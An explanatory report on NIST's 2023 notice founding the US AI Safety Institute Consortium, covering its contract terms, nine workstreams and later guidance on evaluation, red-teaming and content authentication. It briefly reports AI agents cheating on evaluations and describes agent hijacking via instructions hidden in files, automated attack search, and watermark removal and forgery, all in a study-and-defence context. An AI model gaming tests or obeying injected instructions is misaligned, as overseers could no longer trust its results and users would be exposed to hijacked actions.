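# NIST's 2023 notice founding the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

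## What did the notice set up, and on what terms?

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) is a two-page notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST used it to invite companies, universities, non-profit organisations and other government agencies to join a research consortium on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and official announcements, on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST many AI tasks.

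The notice was legally an invitation to do research with NIST. It bound no company, set no safety requirements and offered no grants. Organisations had to apply to take part, and those NIST selected would sign a research contract and contribute expertise, models, data or premises. NIST issued the notice under its general statutory functions, the law that lets federal laboratories make research agreements with outsiders, and the U.S. Code section *Standards for artificial intelligence*, under which the agency advances AI frameworks and guidelines and supports the development of technical standards.

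### The agency, its framework and the executive order

NIST has no regulatory power. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988, according to *NIST*, a profile by the engineers' professional society IEEE. It specialises in metrology, the study of how to make measurements that are valid, repeatable and comparable between laboratories. NIST keeps the country's primary standards for units such as the metre and the kilogram. Its staff also help to write documentary standards, which are published descriptions of an agreed way to carry out a technical process. NIST's *What Is a National Measurement Institute?* reports over 1,500 of these standards-writing activities. The think tank IFP argues that this work has economic value because engineers can test and improve something once they can measure it.

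Before the notice, NIST's main product on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Congress had directed the agency to write it, and NIST (2023) described working closely with public and private organisations for 18 months. NIST is now revising the framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a note that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

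The framework came with a roadmap in which NIST set ten priorities for further work. They included alignment with international standards, guidance on trade-offs between different qualities of a trustworthy system, and methods for finding out whether the AI RMF is effective. NIST also wanted to expand test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its design and suits its purpose. It said its own part in this work would depend partly on its resources, which helps to explain the consortium. NIST wrote in the notice that it wanted members' "additional resources and capabilities" to carry out the executive order, and that it expected some of the results to advance the roadmap too.

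President Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). (President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code.) Its stated purpose was to gain the benefits of AI while reducing harms ranging from fraud and discrimination to national security threats. The first of its eight principles, that AI must be safe and secure, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for safe development and companion documents to its AI RMF and secure-software framework, start an initiative on evaluating harmful capabilities, and set procedures for red-teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail or misbehave). Much of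 the notice's list of nine workstreams repeats these tasks almost word for word.

The order did place duties on companies. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Developers had to report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and their red-team results. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Once NIST had issued guidance on red-team testing, the reported results were to come from tests that followed it, though the order set no pass mark. A company that took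 no part in the consortium could therefore still have to report results from tests that the consortium had helped to design.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. The institute would lead the US government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and give researchers places to test them (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). In the same speech, Raimondo announced the consortium and promised a formal partnership with Britain's own new institute (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," she said (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch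 its own AI safety institute*, Reuters). The notice followed the next day, and in the accompanying press release NIST (2023) called the consortium "a core element" of the institute.

### From letter of interest to contract

An organisation applied by sending a letter of interest through a web form, by email or on paper. Besides an address and a contact person, the letter had to answer three questions:

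1. What role or roles would the organisation play in the consortium?
2. What specific expertise would it bring?
3. What products, services, data or other technical capabilities would it use in the work?

NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters and warned that it would not treat anything in them as proprietary. An AI company could offer a model, but this gave it good reason to say little about how the model worked.

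The agency would then select participants from among the complete letters on a "first come, first served" basis, a rule it kept when it reopened membership in May 2026. It published no scoring scheme and no quota for companies, universities or civil society. But NIST also wrote that work would begin once there were enough signed letters "to address all the necessary components and capabilities", which implies that it was checking the mix of skills as well as the order of arrival. It did not explain how it would reconcile the two, and it did not guarantee any applicant that the consortium would use what they offered.

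Selected organisations had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA). In slides presented to prospective members in November 2023, NIST officials said that "everyone signs the same one" (Tabassi and Taylor, 2023, *A USAISI Workshop*). NIST reserved the right to admit organisations that could not legally enter into a CRADA under a separate agreement.

Under the U.S. Code's definition of a CRADA, the federal laboratory can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The outside partner can provide all of those things and money too. This is why the notice offered no funding.

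Ownership of an invention depends on who made it. If only a member's employee made it, the member may keep the title, and the government normally receives a permanent, free, non-exclusive licence to use it for research or other government purposes. If a laboratory employee made it or helped make it, the laboratory may license or assign the patent to the member, and must offer the member an option on an exclusive licence within a field of use agreed in advance. If several members are involved, the laboratory offers them rights that together equal that exclusive licence. The government again keeps a licence. It can also force a member that holds the title or an exclusive licence to share the invention, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as to meet a health or safety need that the member has not reasonably met.

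The rules on confidentiality probably mattered more than the rules on patents, because the consortium would mostly write guidance and build tests. The government must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from a partner during the research. It may also withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. NIST refused to protect letters of interest in this way, but organisations could get the protection once they joined.

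These are the statutory defaults. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) refers readers to the consortium's own CRADA for the specific terms. In the notice, NIST promised a template only to qualifying applicants.

It is less clear whether members paid to belong. Neither the notice nor the FAQ lists a fee, and nor do NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, written in July 2026 for the same body under a later name. However, VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reports that selected participants pay $1,000 a year. The figure is plausible because the law allows a laboratory to accept funds from its partners.

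### The dates

The notice and the press release of the same day differed on how long applicants had. In the notice, NIST said it would accept letters "on an ongoing basis" and that joint work would start no earlier than 4 December 2023. In the release, it asked for letters by 2 December. In the trade press, ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023) gave the 2 December date, while FedScoop's *NIST seeks participants for new artificial intelligence consortium* (2023) gave only the 4 December start.

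Most likely, 2 December was the deadline for a first round of selection and NIST kept accepting letters after it. The notice mentioned a "continuing opportunity to participate" for late applicants. NIST later reported receiving more than 600 letters up to 15 January 2024, six weeks after the deadline, and only then stopped taking new ones. It has since dated the start of the consortium's work to January 2024.

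A workshop took place on 17 November, between the notice and the deadline, at the Commerce Department in Washington and online. NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023) lists its subjects as gaps in the measurement of AI safety, the sharing of data, models and computing power, and the working groups the community needed. Officials proposed four groups, on generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluation, and society and technology.

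### What NIST asked members to bring

NIST expected members to contribute in four ways. The first it listed was technical expertise in at least one of 17 fields. The notice lists these fields without defining them, and they fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Fields in the notice |
|---|---|
| Measuring and testing | AI metrology; AI red-teaming; TEVV methodologies; psychometrics |
| Building and running systems | Data and data documentation; AI system design and development; AI system deployment |
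| Qualities and oversight of systems | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; AI explainability and interpretability; AI governance |
| People and society | Human-AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methodologies; workforce skills; economic analysis |

Several of these overlap, and an applicant would have struggled to distinguish "trustworthy AI" from "responsible AI". Others are more surprising in a call from a technical agency. Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental traits, such as reasoning ability or personality, through tests. Its practitioners have spent a century studying whether test scores reflect the traits they are supposed to reflect, and anyone who scores an AI model on exam questions faces the same difficulty. Economic analysis and workforce skills concern not the model itself but its effects on markets and the people who have to check it.

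NIST also wanted models, data or products that could demonstrate ways to make AI systems safe and trustworthy through the AI RMF. It asked for infrastructure for consortium projects, and space to host visiting researchers, workshops and conferences. It set no minimum for any of these, so a university department with one relevant specialist could qualify as readily as a company with a frontier model.

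### The "new measurement science"

The consortium's stated aim was to help establish "a new measurement science" for AI that would identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". In other words, NIST wanted tests that were backed by evidence, worked on many systems, and produced results that other organisations could use.

Mammography is an older example of what NIST had in mind. Mammography machines have to give a clear image with as little radiation as possible. Nearly 9,000 US facilities can trace their machines' dose measurements through a chain of calibrations to a NIST physics laboratory in Maryland. Each facility therefore knows what its readings mean and can compare them with those of other facilities.

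AI had nothing like this in 2023. If two laboratories tested the same chatbot for its readiness to give dangerous advice, but used different questions and graders, they would get different scores and have no reference for deciding which was right. NIST's AI RMF had already listed the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness as a problem, along with doubt about whether a given method suits different uses of AI. The notice repeated that putting the framework into practice required better ways to evaluate and validate systems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a National Academies workshop that the choice of method shapes what counts as a risk, how severe the risk appears and whether a remedy seems to work. She added that organisations are often not open about how they measure.

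NIST wanted to tackle this through a consortium because "no one organization knows the 'answer'," as an official told the November workshop, and because the public would not trust a secret answer. The agency published the remarks as *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration* (2023). Tabassi and Taylor pointed to earlier NIST consortia in biotechnology as models, including Genome in a Bottle, which provides authoritative descriptions of benchmark human genomes. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a reference genome stays the same for years, while developers replace their AI models every few months and a test can lose its value once its questions leak into training data.

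NIST planned three kinds of activity for the consortium. It would give members a place to talk and share information, run joint research and development projects, and make it possible to assess "test systems and prototypes" to inform later work on measurement. The purpose of these assessments was to learn how to measure AI systems, not to test products, and the notice created no certificate or safety rating for developers. NIST has since put this limit into the members' contract. The only public statement that the 2026 version lets members make about the consortium includes a sentence saying that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products" under it.

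## What did the notice ask for on testing and securing AI models?

Workstreams 2 to 5 concern AI models themselves. NIST wanted the consortium to work out how to detect dangerous capabilities, how to build models securely, where to test them, and how to attack them to find their weaknesses. NIST has since published on all four subjects, but most of the traceable contributions came from its own staff, the institute and public comment, and it is hard to tie any of the documents to consortium members.

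### What NIST took from the executive order

Section 4.1(a) of the executive order supplied most of the wording for these four workstreams.

| Item in the notice | Matching part of section 4.1(a) | What NIST changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Guidance and benchmarks for harmful capabilities | (i)(C), an initiative on "evaluating and auditing" capabilities | Dropped auditing, and the examples of cybersecurity and biosecurity |
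| 3. Secure development of generative AI | (i)(B), a companion to NIST's secure-software framework | Left out the framework's name |
| 3a. Assessing and managing models | (ii)(A), part of the order's red-teaming task | Moved it under secure development and added privacy-preserving machine learning |
| 3b and 4. Testing environments | (ii)(B), also part of the red-teaming task | Listed it twice, without the order's mention of the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation |
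| 5. Red-teaming | (ii), guidelines for red-team tests | Added skills, and privacy-preserving machine learning again |

Testing environments appear in both 3b and 4, and privacy-preserving machine learning appears in both 3a and 5. Item 3b covers "guidance to ensure the availability" of testing environments, while workstream 4 covers the environments themselves, but the difference would matter little in practice. The Office of the Federal Register filed the notice less than two days after President Biden signed the order, and the repetition looks more like hasty drafting than a deliberate choice.

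NIST gave no reason for dropping the word "auditing," but it may not have fit the consortium. An auditor checks a developer's work against some requirement and reports to someone else. The consortium had no requirements to enforce, and its members included the developers.

### Workstream 2: capabilities that could cause harm

In the notice, NIST asked for guidance and benchmarks for "identifying and evaluating AI capabilities", with a focus on those that could cause harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a voluntary guide, has the fullest official advice on using such tests to judge danger. It covers deliberate misuse, not accidents.

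An evaluation of this kind begins with a threat profile. For example, a developer worried that its model could help an unskilled criminal break into company networks would first describe the attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. The same capability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a hostile state would use an ability to find software flaws in different ways.

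The developer then chooses test items that stand in for the attacker's tasks, with advice from people who know how real attacks happen. The institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to indicate that a model lacks a capability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more realistic tests.

Scoring a model accurately is difficult. Testers have to get the best performance they can out of it, by adjusting prompts, giving it software tools or training it further, because a determined attacker would do the same. They also have to check that the test items were not in the training data. AI agents, which plan and take actions with little supervision, can also spoil a score by cheating. NIST (2026) reported in status slides that the institute had published research on how agents try to cheat on standard evaluations.

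Finally, the institute asks developers to interpret the score by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers could do without it. An attacker may already have tools that work as well as the model, and many harms also require equipment or materials that no model can supply. The institute lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

Even a well-designed test has sampling error. If a hypothetical model answers 120 of 200 items correctly, it scores 60%. If the items are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 53% to 67%. A second model that scores 64% is not clearly better. If the two models answered separate samples of 200 items, the 95% interval for the difference between them would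 run from about 5 points in the first model's favour to 13 in the second's. Distinguishing a 4-point gap from chance would require roughly 1,130 items per model. Giving both models the same items usually helps, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, addresses this problem. It proposes generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI model. NIST illustrated the method with the results of 22 frontier language models on three common benchmarks, and said that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, no statistical method can correct a test that measures the wrong thing. For example, good answers to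 exam questions about network security may be poor evidence that a model can break into a network.

The guidance has moved slowly. The institute released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025. The second draft added appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and the institute took comments on it until 15 March 2025. Ten months later, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* still cited the second draft.

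By then the institute, which the government had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was working on more specific documents. NIST announced a draft of AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. AI 800-3 followed on 17 February, and by late March NIST had published AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after their release.

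The newest draft, SP 2400-801, is numbered differently from the earlier ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses in place of AI. Uplift is how much a model's help improves what people can do, so measuring it is one way to estimate marginal risk. A typical study gives one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compares their work. The draft appeared about two weeks after ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

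It is unclear how much of this came from the consortium. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of AI 800-1, but anyone could comment. The AI Alliance, for instance, sent a detailed response through the public comment process in September 2024 and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. For AI 800-2, NIST credited its own measurement research and the institute's experience of evaluating frontier models alongside leading US AI organisations.

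The best evidence that members contributed is in the March 2026 slides, where NIST listed the consortium's 290-plus organisations among the partners whose agreements give the institute access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. But the entry also covers partners with other agreements, such as the think tank RAND and the testing organisation METR, and does not show who supplied what.

### Workstream 3: building models securely

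When NIST wrote the notice, it already had general advice on secure programming in its Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218. The framework's practices are meant to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, limit the damage from those that remain, and fix their causes. NIST's *There’s Still Time to Comment! Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* adds that buyers can use the framework's vocabulary to discuss security with suppliers. For workstream 3, NIST wanted to extend such practices to generative AI, with special attention to dual-use foundation models.

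Generative AI needs measures beyond those used for ordinary software because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, rather than on code that a reviewer can read. The weights come from training on more text than anyone could read. An attacker can change the model's behaviour by tampering with the training data, without touching the code, and a thief who copies the weights has most of the product.

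SP 800-218A, NIST's July 2024 companion to the framework, therefore covers data and weights as well as code. It recommends that developers check the integrity of data before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model, and control who can access the weights. The companion remains in force, although NIST has been revising the framework itself and took comments on version 1.2 until 30 January 2026.

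The second draft of AI 800-1 is stricter about theft. If a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends developing it only once the risk of unauthorised access is low enough. A developer that learns of a greater risk should change its plans or pause until it has the risk under control. The institute also warns about insiders and suggests limiting staff access to the weights or requiring two people to approve access.

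NIST is now writing advice for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for information systems, and it plans "overlays" that select and adapt the controls relevant to a particular kind of AI. It published a draft outline in January 2026. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST and the institute had started a series of overlays for agentic, predictive and generative AI.

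The notice also put privacy-preserving machine learning under this workstream, meaning techniques for training or using a model without exposing the individual records behind it. If a hospital trains a model on patient records in the ordinary way and releases it, someone might be able to work out from the model's answers that a particular patient was in the data. To reduce that risk, the hospital can use a technique called differential privacy, which limits how far any one patient's record can shift the model at each step of training and then adds random noise.

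The guarantee is that including or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε (epsilon) is a number the hospital chooses. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by about 11%, while at ε = 3 it can become about 20 times as large. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

A supplier can truthfully advertise differential privacy while using an ε so large that it guarantees little privacy. Another part of the executive order, section 9(b), called for NIST guidelines on evaluating such claims. The security firm Corsec lists the resulting guidelines, SP 800-226, among NIST's publications of March 2025.

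None of this can be confidently credited to the consortium, because President Biden had ordered the software companion before the consortium existed, and NIST revises its security publications through public comment.

### Workstream 4: places to test

A testbed is a controlled setting where different people can run the same test and get comparable results. It supplies the data, tasks and scoring method, and sometimes the computers. It can also keep the test data secret, which is difficult for a university that publishes its benchmark or a company that tests its own product.

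NIST's early contribution was a software package called Dioptra. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes it as a free, open-source package that helps people test AI software against adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make it fail. NIST announced it on 26 July 2024, the order's deadline for the main guidelines. Users can run a model under normal conditions and again under attack, then compare the results. They run Dioptra themselves, so they still have to find their own models, data and computers.

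The institute built a more elaborate environment for agents. It imitates the Google Workspace office suite and contains thousands of realistic files generated by language models. Testers use it to study agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The institute described its first experiments in January 2025 and released its improved evaluation code.

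In July 2026, nearly three years after the notice, NIST launched a shared testbed called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026). The testbed is "sequestered": developers submit their models and never see the test data. This is meant to keep test questions from leaking into training data. Organisations that join as data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how top models perform on it. Those that join as model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same tasks.

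The programme is still very small. In its road map, NIST (2026) reported three tests and results from one model at launch. The tests all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST wants to reach hundreds of tests over four phases and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data, but the timing depends on its capacity and the number of participants. None of the three tests evaluates the harmful capabilities in workstream 2.

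AITE is also separate from the consortium. Anyone who accepts its participation agreement can apply, and NIST intends to publish a leaderboard with the name, scores and uncertainty of each eligible model.

Many organisations will have AI systems that no shared test fits. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) introduced a four-stage method for these organisations to design their own tests. The name plays on the decathlon, as a system goes through a series of "events" that together produce data on the qualities the organisation cares about. NIST took comments on the draft from 7 August to 6 October 2026.

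### Workstream 5: red-teaming

In the notice, NIST asked for "guidance, methods, skills and practices" for successful red-teaming. A red team can change its approach after each failed attempt, as a real attacker would, so it is better at finding unexpected flaws than a benchmark, which uses the same questions for every model. But this flexibility also makes results hard to compare, and two teams may reach opposite conclusions just because one had more time.

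The second draft of AI 800-1 gives detailed advice on running a sound red-teaming exercise. A red team needs a defined task and a measure of success, because an instruction to "try to break it" tends to produce anecdotes. For safety reasons, the team often has to attempt a harmless substitute for the real task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants the substitute to be at least as easy as the real task, because failure at a harder one would prove very little. If a capable team fails at an easier task, an attacker will probably fail at the real one.

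The exercise also needs a threat model, which describes the attacker the team is imitating. An attacker who has the model's weights has more options than one who can only type into a public chatbot. The institute recommends giving the team at least as much information as the attacker would have, and comparing the two sides' expertise, time and resources. A team with two weeks cannot fully imitate a state agency with two years, so the organisers can compensate by giving the team more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into parts.

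Testers should know the relevant field, be independent of the developer, and have no reason to want the model to pass. They may also need legal protection, because many companies' terms of service forbid the behaviour a red team has to attempt. NIST says the institute's memoranda of understanding, including some with frontier laboratories, waive these terms so that its staff can look for security problems, and give it access to models before and after release. These agreements are separate from the consortium's CRADA.

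The written record should cover the team's goal, members, resources, access and time, as well as its results. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the team found no serious failures because the model is robust or because the testing was brief.

The institute has also automated part of the work. Its system searches for attacks by repeatedly varying and improving earlier attempts, then measures how much effort it takes to defeat each model. NIST concluded that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. If so, a good score on workstream 2's fixed tests is weak evidence that a model is secure until a red team has tried to defeat the model.

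Red teams also need a common vocabulary, or they will report the same flaw under different names. NIST maintains a classification of attacks on machine learning for this purpose and issued an edition, AI 100-2, in March 2025. Hamin (2026) and co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute drafted its successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November with a new index of attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December.

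AI agents have become the main concern in this area. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure them against outside attacks, hidden backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong objectives even without an attacker. It received about 400 submissions, and in March it listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming.

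## What did it ask for on standards, content, skills and people?

Workstreams 1 and 6 to 9 cover the standards that makers of AI models follow, the content the models produce, the people who test and use them, and the companies that depend on one another to run them. NIST has published the most on content and how people use AI. It has drafted material for standards, but issued little on workforce skills and no separate guidance on the dependencies between companies.

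### Workstream 1: industry standards

In the notice, NIST wanted guidelines, tools and methods "to facilitate the evolution of industry standards" for AI. This wording reflects US practice, in which private standards organisations write most technical standards. Their committees of experts from companies, universities and government negotiate a text until they broadly agree. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them.

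NIST cannot turn its own guidance into a consensus standard. A developer that follows NIST's advice on misuse risk, for example, follows a government document that its competitors and customers never agreed to. A standards committee may adopt that advice, rewrite it or ignore it.

NIST's main attempt to speed up the process is a pilot project on "zero drafts", which it announced in March 2025. According to NIST, people it consulted kept saying that AI standards take too long to write and need expertise from many people who do not usually take part, two problems that are hard to solve together. For each topic, NIST therefore publishes an outline, writes a full draft, revises it in response to public comments and submits it to a standards organisation as a proposal. The committee starts with a detailed text, which it can still change, and people who would never join a committee can comment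 by email.

NIST offered four topics and chose two: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It did not choose technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, or a map of the components and roles in AI systems. The TEVV draft will give organisations a general way to plan their testing, but will not cover specific methods. NIST intends to submit it to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.

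NIST released the full text of the documentation draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported. The TEVV draft was still an outline at the end of July. Neither draft had yet gone to a standards organisation, and formal negotiation will start only once they do.

The consortium has a clearer role in standards work than in most of the work on testing models. NIST listed it in 2026 slides as one of four sources of input to the zero drafts, and the consortium, since renamed, has a task group for the draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

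### Workstream 6: authenticating digital content

The notice called for "guidance and tools for authenticating digital content" and did not mention detecting fakes. NIST took up detection because of section 4.5 of the executive order, which asked the Commerce Department to report on ways to authenticate content, label synthetic content and detect it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) covers all three. It uses "content authentication" to mean establishing that genuine content is genuine. Detection means trying to find out whether AI made or altered something, often when nobody has marked it.

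A signed provenance record is one way to authenticate a photograph. The camera stores information about the picture, such as when and where it was taken, and signs both the picture and the information with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a free specification for such records.

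The most common failure is that the record disappears. Social media platforms often strip it from files, sometimes to protect users' privacy. A thief who extracts a camera's key can also sign fakes with it. A valid signature shows only that the signer vouched for the record, not that the record is true. For instance, a camera might sign a picture that its own AI software has already altered.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In one method for text, a language model uses the preceding words to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before choosing each word, then picks words from the green list more often. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green words.

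Suppose each word is equally likely to be on either list. A person who knows nothing about the lists would use about 100 green words in a 200-word passage, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the model's passage has 140 green words, it is more than five standard deviations above average, and fewer than one in a million human passages would score as high.

Suppose someone paraphrases the passage so that half the words become random with respect to the lists. The expected count falls to 70 + 50 = 120. A detector with its threshold set at 120 would also flag about 1 in 350 human passages. A university that used it on 100,000 human-written essays of this length would wrongly flag nearly 300.

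Watermarks are easier to detect after paraphrasing in longer texts, which contain more evidence. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut detection to 20% for passages of about 225 words. In more practical tests, paraphrasing only slightly reduced accuracy once texts were longer than about 400 words. Researchers have also removed watermarks from images by adding noise and then removing it, and have proved that this works on any watermark that keeps the image close to its original pixels.

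Watermarks can also be forged. In one experiment, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors identified as carrying another model's watermark 80% of the time. Anyone who can edit the code that runs a model can usually switch watermarking off.

The remaining option is looking for traces that AI leaves by accident, such as shadows that do not match the lighting or unusual statistical patterns in a sound recording. This needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. But a detector may work well only on the generators it was built for, and developers of new generators may remove the traces it relies on. People don't reliably spot AI content either. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly classified between 61% and 100% of answers, depending on the language and subject, while other studies found that people did little better than guessing.

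NIST concluded that none of these techniques is a complete solution and that most may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It suggested combining them, for example by adding a durable watermark to an image that also carries a signed record. Even then, a real photograph with a false caption would pass every check, and its authentication mark might make the caption more convincing.

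NIST's later work has mostly been on detection. Its 2024 pilot study tested text generators and AI detectors, and in March 2025 it published plans for similar tests on images, according to its publications list. A separate programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, aims to help forensic examiners assess deepfakes and to show which tools are reliable enough for court. As of March 2026, NIST planned to release the first kit of tools, data and benchmarks that September. None of the renamed consortium's task groups covers content authentication.

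### Workstream 7: workforce skills

NIST wanted "guidance and criteria" for the skills of people who work with AI, including risk management, test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), and knowledge of the field in which an organisation uses a system. Judging by its workforce documents, NIST has not published such criteria for AI risk managers or testers.

The Defense Department has described both jobs. In DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, a tester has to write test plans that match a system's requirements, decide how rigorous the testing should be, judge how much assurance the results provide, and explain any concerns to leaders. A separate AI Risk & Ethics Specialist assesses technical and social risks from a system's design or purchase through its use. In the DoD Cyber Exchange list of roles, the entry for the matching NIST role is "N/A" for both jobs.

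NIST presumably included "domain-specific expertise" in the workstream because testing an AI system takes knowledge of its subject as well as statistics. For a chatbot that advises people on housing benefit, for example, "gives accurate advice" is too vague to test until the tester decides which claimants and questions to cover, how many cases are enough, and which mistakes are serious. A tester needs to know housing law to judge that a wrong deadline, which could lead to someone losing their home, is more serious than a wrong office address.

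The closest thing NIST has issued is part of its NICE Framework, a catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity work. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements on AI security. They describe what a learner needs in order to understand AI systems and use them securely. An employer could use them to plan a training course, but not to decide whether someone is competent to evaluate a medical model. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, NIST also said it would work on adding AI to specific cybersecurity job roles.

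The Department of Labor has published an AI literacy framework for workers in general, but it has a different purpose. None of the consortium's 2026 task groups is on workforce skills.

### Workstream 8: how people make sense of AI

This workstream was the most open-ended. NIST proposed to "explore the complexities at the intersection of society and technology", including how people understand and use AI in different settings. NIST's main response is a research programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

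Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explained in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the harm it will cause. Benchmarks usually cover only the model's answers, but the harm from a bad answer also depends on whether it reaches someone, how that person interprets it and acts on it, and the circumstances.

If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, but sounds so authoritative that users follow 90% of that advice, they act on dangerous advice in 1.8% of conversations. If a second chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations, but encourages users to check with a pharmacist and they follow only 20% of it, they act on dangerous advice in 1% of conversations. The second chatbot is less accurate but safer in use, which testing the answers alone would not show.

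In the pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, reported. NIST tested them on three everyday tasks that stood in for more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. This represented the protection of private or dangerous information.
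- **Meal Planner.** It had to respect dietary needs and preferences, as a stand-in for risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder.** It had to give factual travel advice, which represented the risk of a model stating falsehoods confidently.

NIST tested the applications in three ways for each task. It sent them a fixed set of prompts, had red-teamers try to make them break their rules, and ran what it called field testing, in which ordinary users pursued their own goals. An application could fail by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information, so it could not pass by refusing every question.

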